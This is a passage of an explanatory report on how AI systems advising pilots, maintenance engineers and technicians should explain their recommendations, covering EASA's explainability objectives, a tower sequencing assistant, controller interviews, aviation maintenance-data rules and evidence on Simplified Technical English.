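# Written explanations of AI recommendations for pilots, engineers and maintenance crews, and how their usability is judged

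## Who reads these explanations, and what do they need them for?

AI systems now advise the people who fly and maintain aircraft. They propose airports for diversions, flag engine parts that will probably fail within weeks, and rank the likely causes of faults. Some also give a short written explanation of why they recommend an action, what data they used and what their limits are. Here, "operator" means the person who acts on the advice, whether pilot, engineer or technician. Aviation law uses the word for the company that runs the flights, which is called an airline here.

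If thunderstorms close an airliner's destination airport forty minutes before arrival, an assistant on the flight deck might recommend "Divert to B." The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses this kind of assistant as an example in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning; the details here are illustrative. The explanation beneath the recommendation might read: "B rather than C because crosswind at C exceeds the landing limit until 15:30. Weather from 14:20 reports. Parking at B not checked." A captain who has just heard over the radio that the wind at C has dropped can then tell which part of the reasoning is out of date. With only the recommendation, the captain could accept or reject B but couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

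A cockpit alert does a simpler job. It comes on when a measured value leaves its permitted range, and modern aircraft often display the matching checklist with it, as Zhang, Liu and Hußmann describe in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021). Designers set both the threshold and the checklist long before the flight. A manual entry is even more fixed, because the manufacturer prescribes the same steps for every aircraft the entry covers. A trained model instead computes its recommendation for one particular flight, from data the crew mostly hasn't seen, and a change in that data may produce a different airport. Training can teach pilots how the assistant works in general, which EASA calls latent explainability, but not why it recommended airport B today.

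Accounts differ on how far such systems have spread. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, write that the cautious phase of adoption in maintenance is over, though several of their figures for AI's benefits come from vendors and trade sites. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writes more cautiously that industry is exploring both assistance to aircrew and predictive maintenance, and that the near-term uses will probably be incremental. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies developing AI products for cockpits, and some products for small private aircraft are already on the market.

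### Pilots

A pilot who receives a recommendation has to accept it, reject it or look for another option, and someone has to fly the aircraft in the meantime. The pilot may have several minutes to decide on a diversion, but only a second or two after an engine failure on the take-off run. Two pilots share the work, one flying and one monitoring, but the captain makes the final decision and carries full responsibility for the flight.

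Pilots' current instruments require very little reading. One of the four pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed does not read hydraulic pressure as a number; 260 or 280 bar makes no difference to him as long as the display is green. A sentence takes a busy crew more effort to read than a green display. EASA wants concise explanations when time is short, but states elsewhere in the same document that a real-time explanation brings no benefit in a time-critical situation. The examples above show how the two statements fit together. Three short sentences are useful forty minutes from the destination, but during a rejected take-off they can wait until the aircraft has stopped.

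The closest guide to how long readers have for an explanation comes from air traffic control, where the work is different but the time pressure is similar. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for tower controllers at Alicante that proposes the order in which aircraft use the runway. They allow the controller less than 5 seconds for an overview of traffic, less than 10 seconds for a change in the order and its main reason, less than a minute for the full data behind the change, and one to five minutes for a log after the shift. The 10-second text gives an expected time on the runway and, if two aircraft have swapped places, a few words to mark the swap. These limits are design targets, not measured reading times. The team adapted them from a military scheme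 and adjusted them after an early session with controllers. A cockpit may need shorter limits.

Pilots' needs are clearest when they disagree with the system. One interviewee wanted to know why the system proposed one course when he had another in mind, so that he could either accept it or overrule it. But explanation was a lesser worry for all four interviewees. They talked much more about automation that works badly once a flight becomes complicated, and then requires extra inputs or makes unsuitable suggestions just when the crew is busiest. Human-factors researchers call this clumsy automation, and an explanation nobody has time to read would be an example. The sample is tiny, and three of the four were test pilots with a fighter background; only one had flown for an airline.

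### Engineers

The word "engineer" has more than one meaning in aviation. In Britain and many Commonwealth countries, a licensed aircraft maintenance engineer works in the hangar and certifies repairs. Americans call that person a mechanic or technician, and for them an engineer is more likely to design aircraft or analyse data in an office. EASA uses the word in both senses in its concept paper, which refers to "engineers (developer or maintainer)" and later names the maintenance engineer as the person who uses an AI system's advice. From here on, "engineer" means the office specialist who watches data from a whole fleet and decides whether a part should come off an aircraft.

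The AI systems that serve this reader predict faults before they become apparent. Miller and colleagues describe models that use engine temperatures, pressures and vibrations to predict which component will fail, and others that do the same for landing gear, hydraulics and electronics. Airlines use the predictions to shift from replacing parts at fixed intervals to replacing them when their condition requires it. The systems also match a repair to a gap in the aircraft's schedule and propose the parts and people for it.

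Suppose the AI recommends removing a fuel pump within ten days. The engineer can order the removal, ask for an inspection first, or leave the pump in place and monitor it. Removing a healthy pump wastes months of useful life and ties up a spare, but if the engineer ignores a correct prediction, the pump may fail far from base. The engineer has hours or days to decide, and can open the sensor history and look at the same pump on other aircraft. The explanation can therefore be longer than a pilot's, and it should help the engineer compare the options. It should show which readings changed, when the change began, which other aircraft they were compared with, and how often earlier warnings of this kind were right. Responsibility is also more spread out than in the cockpit, because the engineer decides on behalf of the airline's airworthiness organisation and someone else does the work and signs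 for it.

### Technicians and certifying staff

A maintenance technician may also use an AI system when an aircraft arrives at the gate with a fault message and a tool ranks the possible causes. Miller and colleagues mention language-processing systems that search years of maintenance records for recurring or intermittent faults. The technician has to decide what to test first, sometimes before the next departure and sometimes with a night in the hangar to work. Technicians know the aircraft's systems and can look at the part, but they may know nothing about the statistics behind the ranking.

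A person, not the AI system, has to sign for maintenance work. As EASA describes the European rules, a human signs off each maintenance task once it is complete, and certifying staff, who have the authority to release the aircraft to service, do so with a further signature. In the United States, Part 43 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) similarly limits who may approve an aircraft for return to service. A wrong guess about the cause of a fault wastes the technician's time, but a wrong statement about how to do the repair can lead a certifier to sign for incorrect work.

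Maintenance staff want to know how AI systems reach their results. Miller and colleagues surveyed 102 maintenance staff online between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third were technicians, a third were managers, and the rest had other roles. About 80% called it extremely or very important to understand how AI systems make decisions, and 89% said the same about being able to override them. Only 37% said they trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks. (The paper reports 96% for the wish to understand because it also counts people who answered "somewhat important", though the three shares add up to 95%.) The question about understanding concerned AI systems in general rather than any particular text, so the answers are good evidence that staff want explanations but poor evidence of what kind would meet their needs.

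### Why an AI text cannot replace the manual

The law requires technicians to follow approved maintenance data, meaning the manuals and instructions that the manufacturer, the regulator or in some cases the airline has issued for the job. Pilots and office engineers face this constraint to a lesser degree.

In the United States, *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions for continued airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For airlines, the maintenance manual that their operating certificate requires counts as acceptable unless the FAA gives notice otherwise. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 120 77A* also describes this option.

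The European rules come from Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014. Britain kept them when it left the EU, with its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) as the regulator. CAA's *M.A.401 Maintenance data* requires whoever maintains an aircraft to have access to and use "only applicable current maintenance data". This data includes the regulator's own requirements, airworthiness directives (binding safety orders for a type of aircraft or part) and the instructions that manufacturers and other holders of design approvals publish. CAA's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* puts the same duty on maintenance organisations. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19104*, an organisation may neither perform the maintenance nor release it if the data is unavailable or out of date.

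Neither list includes the output of an AI model. The American rule is looser, since the FAA may accept other methods and an airline can revise its own manual, and could in principle use an AI system to draft the revision. The revised manual would have legal standing because it had gone through the airline's and the FAA's procedures, so model output shown on a tablet without that review would still have none.

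An AI text can therefore point to a task and give reasons for choosing it. A useful one might read: "Likely cause: left bleed-air valve. The same three messages came before a valve fault in 7 of 9 earlier cases on this fleet. Test the valve as in the troubleshooting manual," followed by the task number and the revision. It should not paraphrase the test. If the paraphrase omits a caution or gives a torque value from an old revision, the technician who follows it has broken the rule, even if the repair holds.

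The boundary is less clear for fault-finding than for repair. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, lists the troubleshooting manual among the typical maintenance data for an engine, so the approved data already covers much of what an AI adviser advises on. Advice about which suspected cause to test first doesn't override the manual, but advice to skip one of the manual's tests probably does.

### Explainability, trust and the other terms

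EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It distinguishes two kinds by audience. Technical explainability, which EASA calls "development and post-operations explainability", serves developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a highly detailed view of the model's inner workings. Operational explainability serves people who use the system at work and need reasons that fit the task. These definitions come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. EASA (2026) released a successor, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until August 2026.

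EASA lists maintenance staff both among the end users of AI applications and, with safety investigators, among those who analyse what an application has done. This makes sense because the two listings cover different jobs. A technician finding out why an onboard AI system went wrong needs technical explainability, while one taking an AI system's advice about a valve needs operational explainability.

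Venditti and colleagues distinguish technical from operational explainability by stage of design. In their account, technical explainability concerns the choice of model and the methods applied to it, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Operational explainability comes at the end, when the explanations exist and the designer has to decide what to show, when and for how long. This division is a little too neat, because a designer cannot show a reason that no method has extracted from the model, and a clear, well-timed sentence can still give a false reason.

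The remaining terms come from the study of people at work with machines. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A crew has it if they know that the storm has closed the destination and can predict how much fuel they will have at B. Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Reading an explanation adds to workload, even when it saves the reader the effort of working out the answer alone.

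Trust is a belief that the system's advice is good, and people can report it in a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the advice. Either can occur without the other. A technician with a departure in twenty minutes may follow a ranking that he distrusts, and a captain who trusts the assistant may still check the weather at B. EASA's glossary blurs this distinction by describing reliance as choosing to depend on the system or to trust in it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. High trust can undermine that as easily as low trust can, so the distinction matters for everything that evaluators measure.

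Usability is the degree to which the intended readers can use the text to do their task correctly, in the time they have and without undue effort. European certification rules for flight decks already contain very similar principles, and EASA says their purpose is to prevent crew errors as far as possible. By that standard, a text that leads pilots to misjudge the fuel is not usable, even if they enjoy reading it. For any explanation of this kind, we therefore need to know what makes it good for the particular reader who has to act on it, and how to judge whether it is good.

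## What do aviation regulators require of an explanation?

EASA gives the most detailed official answer so far. Its 2024 concept paper contains ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. Each is one sentence describing what the applicant (the company seeking approval for an AI system) should achieve. Six come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a sketch of how the applicant might meet the objective. None of this is binding, and EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. But it may already refer to them when it certifies a particular product, so a company building a diversion assistant now has good reason to follow them.

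### Which systems need an explanation

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they take over from the user. The need for explanation depends on the level.

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | Explanation needed in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, augmentation | Improves information the user already gets | Better detection of nearby traffic | No more than for existing systems |
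| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose | An assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Does set tasks towards the user's goal | Automatic configuration for the approach | Enough for the user to work alongside it |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares a goal with the user and adapts the division of work | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue |
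| 3A, more autonomous | Acts alone unless the user overrides it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

The need for explanations begins at Level 1B because the user's job changes there. A better traffic display gives pilots the same kind of information to use in the same way, so the existing rules for displays are enough. A diversion assistant does part of the reasoning the crew used to do, so the crew needs to know the reasons for its recommendation in order to decide. EASA expects users to know less about the logic behind the output as systems take on more, and users may then trust the system less and work less well with it. At Level 3B there is nobody to read an explanation during the flight, though investigators may want one afterwards.

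The boundary between Levels 1A and 1B is harder to draw in maintenance. "Fuel pump 2 will probably fail within ten days" could be read as information or as advice to remove the pump. EASA's examples for these levels don't resolve this, because they come from flying, air traffic control and drones. The engineer who receives that sentence has to choose whether to remove the pump, inspect it or wait, which is a good reason to treat the sentence as Level 1B, however the developer classifies it.

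Level 1B is also the most important level for the next few years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, notes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

### What the text should contain

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out the need for explanation for each output relevant to the user's task. For example, a diversion assistant may suggest an airport and a route and estimate the fuel needed. The crew might need reasons for the choice of airport but only a data source for the fuel estimate.

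Under EXP-11, an explanation should have a "clear and unambiguous form". The means of compliance adds that users should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task, and be better able to carry out the action they intend. Clarity therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, since an abbreviation that every captain knows may be unfamiliar to an engineer.

EXP-12 concerns relevance. An explanation is relevant if the reader can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. A sentence can be true and readable but still irrelevant. For example, "The model compared 212 variables" doesn't help a captain judge whether airport B is an appropriate choice.

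EASA lists six kinds of content that an explanation might include. This table gives an invented example of each.

| Kind of content | Diversion to airport B | Removal of a fuel pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | Land with the required fuel reserve | Avoid a failure away from base |
| The history behind the model | Trained on this airline's European flights | Trained on failures of this pump type since 2019 |
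| The way of reasoning | Crosswind counted most, then runway length | Outlet pressure counted most, then temperature |
| The context | Crosswind at C above the limit until 15:30 | Outlet pressure down 8% over 40 flights |
| The strategy | Accepts higher passenger costs for a longer runway | Accepts some lost pump life to avoid a delay |
| The data sources | Airport weather reports from 14:20 | Sensor data up to last night's flight |

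EASA offers all six only as a first set of possibilities, and together they would be far too long for most moments in a cockpit. The history behind the model probably belongs in training. There is more reason to show data sources on the screen, because weather data can come from several places that differ in values and reliability. EASA considers it fundamental that both pilots work from the same source.

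The list doesn't cover the option that the system rejected, yet a captain who was planning to go to C mainly wants to know what is wrong with C. EASA addresses this in its objectives for Level 2B. If the user's solution differs from the system's, the system should propose alternatives, state their outcomes in terms such as time, workload and miles flown, and make the reasons available. The user can then accept or reject the proposal. This approach doesn't require a virtual co-pilot, and designers of simple diversion assistants would do well to adopt it.

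### How much detail, and when

EXP-13 leaves the amount of detail to the applicant, who should consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A novice may need reasons that an expert already knows. A very short text saves effort but may leave the user unsure what the system has done. EASA asks applicants to balance detail against effort but gives no scale for measuring detail.

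EASA's advice about trust is more doubtful. It suggests that users who trust the system may accept fewer details, and that those with little trust may ask for more. This is a plausible description of users but would make a poor design rule, because a pilot who trusts the assistant too much would get the shortest text, with the fewest facts that could reveal a mistake.

Under EXP-14, where users can customise the system, they should be able to set the level of detail of explanations. EASA describes three ways to set this level. The designer can fix a default, users can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits the designer has set. Personal settings need care in a two-pilot cockpit, because the captain and the first officer could read different reasons for the same diversion.

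Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when the explanation appears, and under EXP-16, they should provide a way to get an explanation, or more of it, on request. If an action will affect the flight, the information should come before it. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower the undercarriage. The crew should know beforehand because this changes how the aircraft performs, and advance notice avoids startling them. Reasons that concern the longer term can come while the system acts. Others can come afterwards if time was short, if the user asks for them only then, or if the designer wants to update the crew's understanding of the situation.

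EXP-16 makes it safer to keep explanations short. If the captain can open the full weather comparison with one touch, the designer can leave it off the first screen. But the option helps only people who have a free hand and some spare time, and who suspect that something is missing.

### Validity, warnings and trust

Objective EXP-17 is a single sentence: for each output relevant to the task, the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". It has no means of compliance, and EASA doesn't define a valid explanation there. One reading is that the facts in the explanation must be correct, for example that the wind at C really is above the limit. A stricter reading is that those facts must also have produced the recommendation. Suppose the model chose B mainly because handling costs are lower there, but the explanation mentions only the wind. The explanation is valid on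 the first reading but not on the second, and a captain who hears that the wind has dropped will wrongly conclude that the system should now prefer C.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, which might include certain aircraft types, airports and kinds of weather. EASA wants software to monitor whether the inputs stay within those bounds and whether confidence in the output is as high as expected. Under EXP-18, users' training and instructions should include procedures for handling what these monitors may report. Under EXP-19, users should learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. For the diversion assistant, a warning might read: "Airport D is outside the approved data. Ranking not valid. Plan manually." Neither objective determines whether a confidence figure should appear beside every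 ordinary recommendation.

A warning like this will probably reduce the crew's trust, and it should. EASA makes the same point with the example of an explanation that reports a malfunction. Explanation is one of several things that affect trust, along with the user's past experience, the system's maturity and how predictable its decisions are. Its effect also depends on the situation and the user's training. But in the same pages EASA lists reinforcing trust as a reason to give an explanation after the event, which a designer could take as permission to write persuasive text. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper from the European and international pilots' federations, instead names calibrated trust as a priority for regulation, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs.

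### How one design turns the objectives into layers

The Alicante tower assistant, called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, shows how a team can apply these objectives. It is one of six prototypes in HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI assistants in aviation.

The assistant first uses a machine-learning model to predict how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. An optimisation program then looks for the order of arrivals and departures that lets the last aircraft use the runway as early as possible. Alicante's controllers supplied the program's constraints. The order can change whenever the program runs again, for example because an arriving aircraft has altered its speed or a departing one has started its engines.

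Venditti and colleagues attach their reading limits to four levels of explanation, each of which contains the one before.

| Level | Content | When and how controllers see it | Target reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before or during work, on a click | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Position in the order and main reason for a change | During work, by pointing at the aircraft | Under 10 seconds |
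| 3 | Full data and steps behind the change | During work, by clicking on the sequence number | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes in the session | After work, for review and training | 1 to 5 minutes |

The phrases come from fixed rules, so the same event always produces the same words. For the expected time, the team tried several phrases and kept the most concise, "Expected time to use the runway". The mark for a swap is "New #1:" followed by the callsign of the aircraft now in front. Because the wording hardly varies, controllers can quickly find the part they need.

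This design matches much of EXP-13 to EXP-16. The text is short when traffic is heavy, more is available on request, and the longest version is available only after the shift. In early consultations, controllers wanted little more than the order and a brief reason at peak times, and the steps behind it at quieter times.

Level 2 is supposed to give the main reason for a change, but the sample phrases give only its result. A controller learns that another aircraft is now first and when each will use the runway, but has to go to level 3 to find out whether this happened because someone slowed down or started an engine. The result may be all a busy controller wants, but it gives little by the standard of EXP-12, because the controller can't assess the new order from the result alone.

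The four levels come from construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out in 2003. According to the theory, people think about distant things in abstract terms, such as general features and goals, and about near things in concrete detail. Distance can mean time, space, how close a person feels to someone, or how likely an event seems. McDermott and Folds applied the theory in 2022 in the military scheme that the HAIKU team adapted. That scheme has six layers, from a main claim that takes about ten seconds to read to a complete record that takes more than an hour. The team kept only the layers that suited the controllers' tasks.

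Construal level theory explains the design less well than the paper suggests. According to the theory, a controller should think concretely about a change in the runway order, because it is about as near as an event can be. But the assistant gives the least detail about such changes and the most about events that are already over. The practical reason is time pressure, which EASA's objectives already cover. The layers may still be good ones, but evidence for the theory doesn't show that they are.

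The team scheduled the main test of the explanations, a final validation with a realistic prototype, for the end of 2025. Before that, controllers had seen only simple mock-ups. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's public listing of HAIKU's output, includes a validation framework and a plan for the first validation, but no results from the final one. It therefore contains no figures showing whether controllers read level 2 in under ten seconds or understand it.

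### Do users want explanations at all?

EASA assumes in its objectives that users of AI systems at Level 1B and above need explanations. Researchers in air traffic control have started to question this, partly because of earlier experiments. In two of them, controllers preferred the version with no explanation, and in another project greater transparency had no main effect on how controllers responded to advice.

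For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries before designing anything. Each interview lasted two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict between two aircraft and proposed turning one and changing the altitude of the other. They then said whether they would need an explanation for each of eleven goals they might have at that point, such as checking safety or settling a disagreement.

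All eight controllers wanted an explanation to help them write a report afterwards, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system, and six to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted reasons, and the others either didn't or were undecided. One said they would mostly not need an explanation after rejecting the advice. When the controllers agreed with the advice, seven needed no explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request.

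Demand for explanations was highest where there was the least time pressure. The controllers also tended to rank safety as the most important of the eleven goals, and reports and talks with supervisors as the least important, though with eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). So the number of people who want an explanation is a poor guide to where one would most improve safety.

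Five of the eight controllers thought an explanation unnecessary when the goal was to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system. This fits poorly with EXP-13, in which EASA expects users with low trust to ask for more detail. One controller argued that someone who distrusts the system will also doubt its explanations, while another thought more detail might be needed to convince that person. Both reactions seem reasonable, but they would call for opposite designs.

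The controllers' wishes on timing and form fit EASA's objectives better. Two wanted explanations on demand when they doubted the system, and one of them wanted these at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Another proposed a "Why?" button that would bring up text or highlight the aircraft concerned on the radar screen. Several wanted to switch explanations on and off, and one was happy with keywords in imperfect English. A button also lets controllers skip explanations when they already agree with the system, which the system usually can't detect for itself.

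However, preferences like these are a weak reason to leave explanations out. Fennedy and colleagues warn that people favour information that fits what they already believe, and a controller who agrees with the system may share its mistake. One who disagrees and doesn't want to know the system's reasons may be rejecting good advice. The study also concerned an imaginary system, so none of the eight controllers had to act on its advice while aircraft converged. Pilots and technicians may also have different preferences from controllers.

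### From guidance to law

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The comment period was three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). A second proposal will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the regulations to be amended include those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

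EASA told Halldale that the draft covers explainability and human oversight, and that operational explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and step in safely when necessary. This emphasises limitations more than the six kinds of content in EXP-12 do. The draft also rules out learning during operation in safety-related systems, so the model changes only through controlled updates. This makes explanations easier to check, because the model can't learn between updates and stop behaving as an explanation described it in testing.

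Over-reliance, which means following the system even when it is wrong, is also moving from the ethics assessment to the human-factors objectives, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides that invites comments on the draft. This should make over-reliance a problem for the people who design displays, text and training, where previously it was one item in a review of values. The change could also correct the 2024 paper's emphasis on building trust, if the final objectives require evidence that users reject bad advice.

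The pressure for binding rules comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. EASA drafted the specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. These include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), which covers awareness of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. A company that makes a cockpit assistant will probably meet these requirements by following EASA's specifications rather than the Act itself.

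EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. EASA says it extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. EASA's consultation page still labels it "proposed", so Issue 02 remains the last finished version. Issue 02 applies for now only to machine learning in a narrower sense, and defers the category that includes large language models, which generate text. A company that wants a language model to write its explanations therefore can't rely on Issue 02 alone to show that both that model and the system making the recommendations are acceptable.

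In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes that a maintenance tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that fits the risk. A technician can check a diagnosis by testing the suspected valve before replacing it. But if an engineer leaves a pump in place because the system predicts no failure, nobody has checked the prediction, and the explanation may be the only evidence the engineer has.

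Outside the EU, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework, in which explainability is one of four building blocks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is more general. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and, unlike EASA's framework, does not list objectives for explanations. It favours small steps, beginning with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

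### What "clear" leaves open

The two regulators are closer on the rules that already govern flight decks. European certification specification CS 25.1302 and the American rule with the same number both require information for the crew to be clear, unambiguous and usable in a way that suits the urgency of the task. EXP-11 and EXP-15 apply these ideas to AI, and EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. The design has to prevent errors and also let crews manage the errors they still make. This suggests asking whether a pilot is likely to misread an explanation, and whether a pilot who did would notice the mistake in time.

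CS 25.1302 applies to large aeroplanes, and matching provisions exist for helicopters and some other aircraft. In its concept paper's review of existing human-factors rules, EASA finds no design requirements in air traffic management that AI requirements could be attached to, and it names none for maintenance tools. Yet it expects maintenance engineers to benefit from operational explainability as crews do. A company that writes explanations for maintenance staff therefore has the new objectives but no established practice to help interpret them.

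No objective sets a pass mark. Twelve pilots might read the diversion text in a simulator, and eleven might be able to explain why the assistant prefers B while the twelfth believes that C is closed. EXP-11 doesn't settle whether this text is clear, because it doesn't specify how many readers to test, how busy they should be, how long they may take or whether one dangerous misreading outweighs several harmless ones. The requirement that an explanation be "relevant" has the same problem, since its means of compliance mostly repeats the objective. The applicant has to propose a test and a threshold and persuade EASA that they are adequate, and EASA could accept different ones from two companies.

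Catastrophic equipment failures must be so improbable that designers commonly work to a target of one in a billion flight hours. Flight-deck guidance sets no such target for human error because, as EASA summarizes it, the probability of error is impossible to predict. That is a sound reason not to require a predicted rate of misreading in service, but a weaker reason to have no threshold in a test, where an evaluator can count how many pilots misread a sentence and how many of them would have flown to the wrong airport.

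## What makes the text clear, consistent and actionable for each role?

A text is clear if its intended readers understand it correctly on one reading, in the time they have. It is consistent if the same facts are given in the same terms and numbers every time and for every reader. It is actionable if the reader can tell from it what to do or check next. EASA's objective of a "clear and unambiguous form" covers only clarity.

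In an invented example, one engine of a twin-engined airliner has 9 quarts of oil at 14:00 and is losing 2 quarts an hour. The minimum for continued running is 4 quarts, which the engine will reach in 2.5 hours, at 16:30. The destination is 3.5 hours away, and an alternate airport, B, is 1.5 hours away. An AI system recommends diverting to B. The pilots must decide whether to divert, an engineer at the airline's base must decide what to send to B, and a technician at B will have to find out where the oil went.

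### Clarity and controlled language

Aviation already has a standard for clear technical English. ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE) is a controlled language, which means its vocabulary and grammar are restricted. It belongs to ASD, the trade association of Europe's aerospace and defence companies. According to ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, European airlines asked for a common language in 1979 because manufacturers' manuals varied widely in style and some airlines had to translate parts of them for their staff. The current issue, from January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary, which ASD says contains approximately 900 approved words and 1,200 unapproved ones with suggested replacements. Companies can add their own technical nouns and verbs.

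In an anecdote from AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007), a service bulletin "proscribed", or forbade, a maintenance procedure. The technician mistook the word for "prescribed" and carried out the procedure.

Several STE rules apply directly to the oil case:

- Each approved word normally has one meaning. "Fall" means to move down by gravity, so an oil quantity decreases but does not fall. "About" means "concerned with", so a writer who means "approximately" has to use that word.
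- Each approved word is normally one part of speech. "Check" is only a noun. Writers use "make sure" where they might otherwise have written "verify", "confirm" or "ensure", as TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English* explains.
- Instructions use the active voice and the command form: "Install the component."
- If readers need to know a condition before they do a step, the condition comes first.

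The rule about "fall" is useful because someone at B could read "oil falling on No. 1 engine" as either a dropping gauge reading or an oil drip.

Simplified Technical English suits manuals better than recommendations. In a manual, an imperative verb is an order the technician must follow. "Divert to B" from an AI system has the same grammar but is only a proposal. The simplest remedy is to put "Recommendation" before it.

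The standard is also hard to write in. ASD advises writers to have advanced English and good technical knowledge of their subject, and warns that no checking software can replace the standard. A program can flag "falling" as an unapproved use, but it may not be able to detect that the writer has named the wrong engine.

### Does controlled language reduce errors?

The best-known experiment on Simplified English used work cards, which list the steps of a maintenance job. According to a conference paper about the experiment, *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), it was the first test of the language on documents that technicians use at work. The FAA's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996) contains the full account.

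The researchers used four Boeing cards, two easy and two difficult, that existed in both an older style and Simplified English, as STE was then called. They recruited 175 licensed technicians at eight maintenance sites of major US airlines. Each technician read one version of one card and answered about 20 questions. These generally alternated between a technical detail and its location on the card, and both kinds counted towards the score.

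| Group | Errors with the older style | Errors with Simplified English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native English speakers (157) | 17% | 15% |
| Non-native speakers (18) | 31% | 13% |
| Easy cards | 17% | 19% |
| Difficult cards | 18% | 11% |
| All technicians | 18% | 14% |

Non-native speakers gained most, with their comprehension score rising from 69% to 87%, level with native speakers. But this result compares just nine people who read the older style with nine who read Simplified English. The FAA also reports an overall rise from 76% to 86%, which seems to give the 18 non-native speakers the same weight as the 157 native ones. The drop in errors from 18% to 14% is a fairer summary of the whole sample. In the main analysis, the effect of language across all four cards was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073), and the clear gain was on the difficult cards.

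The difficult cards had about 500 words each, with 17 to 19 words per sentence and at least a quarter of their sentences in the passive. An on-screen AI explanation of three short sentences is more like the easy cards, on which Simplified English made no significant difference. STE will probably help most with the longer texts that engineers and technicians read.

Outside the United States, the evidence is weaker. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested Boeing task cards on 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican technical schools and found a small gain that was not statistically significant. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart) tested 41 non-native speakers from 21 countries at a college in British Columbia. It also found no significant difference overall, though the results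 suggested that weaker readers benefited more.

The largest study, by Colin Drury and two colleagues for the FAA, involved 941 maintenance staff in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States. AeroSafety World reports that Simplified English had "no consistent effect" for non-native speakers outside the United States. Glossaries and bilingual coaches made no significant difference either. Only translation into the reader's language consistently helped, and a partial translation that left the technical terms in English worked as well as a full one. This suggests that AI text should be written in the technician's language, with part names exactly as they appear in the English manual.

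Simplification can also remove too much. Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation?*, studied 8.2 million words of maintenance manuals and compared ten pairs of sentences with and without particular features. When they removed "that" after verbs such as "check" and "feel", software scores for the links between sentences dropped sharply. They argue that experienced technicians can supply missing links but novices may not be able to. No technicians read the sentences, so this is a prediction. One of the simplified versions also changes the meaning of an instruction, which a readability score does not detect. The original instruction applies when a hard freeze is coming and the tyres will freeze to the ground. The simplified version splits this into two sentences, so either condition alone triggers the instruction.

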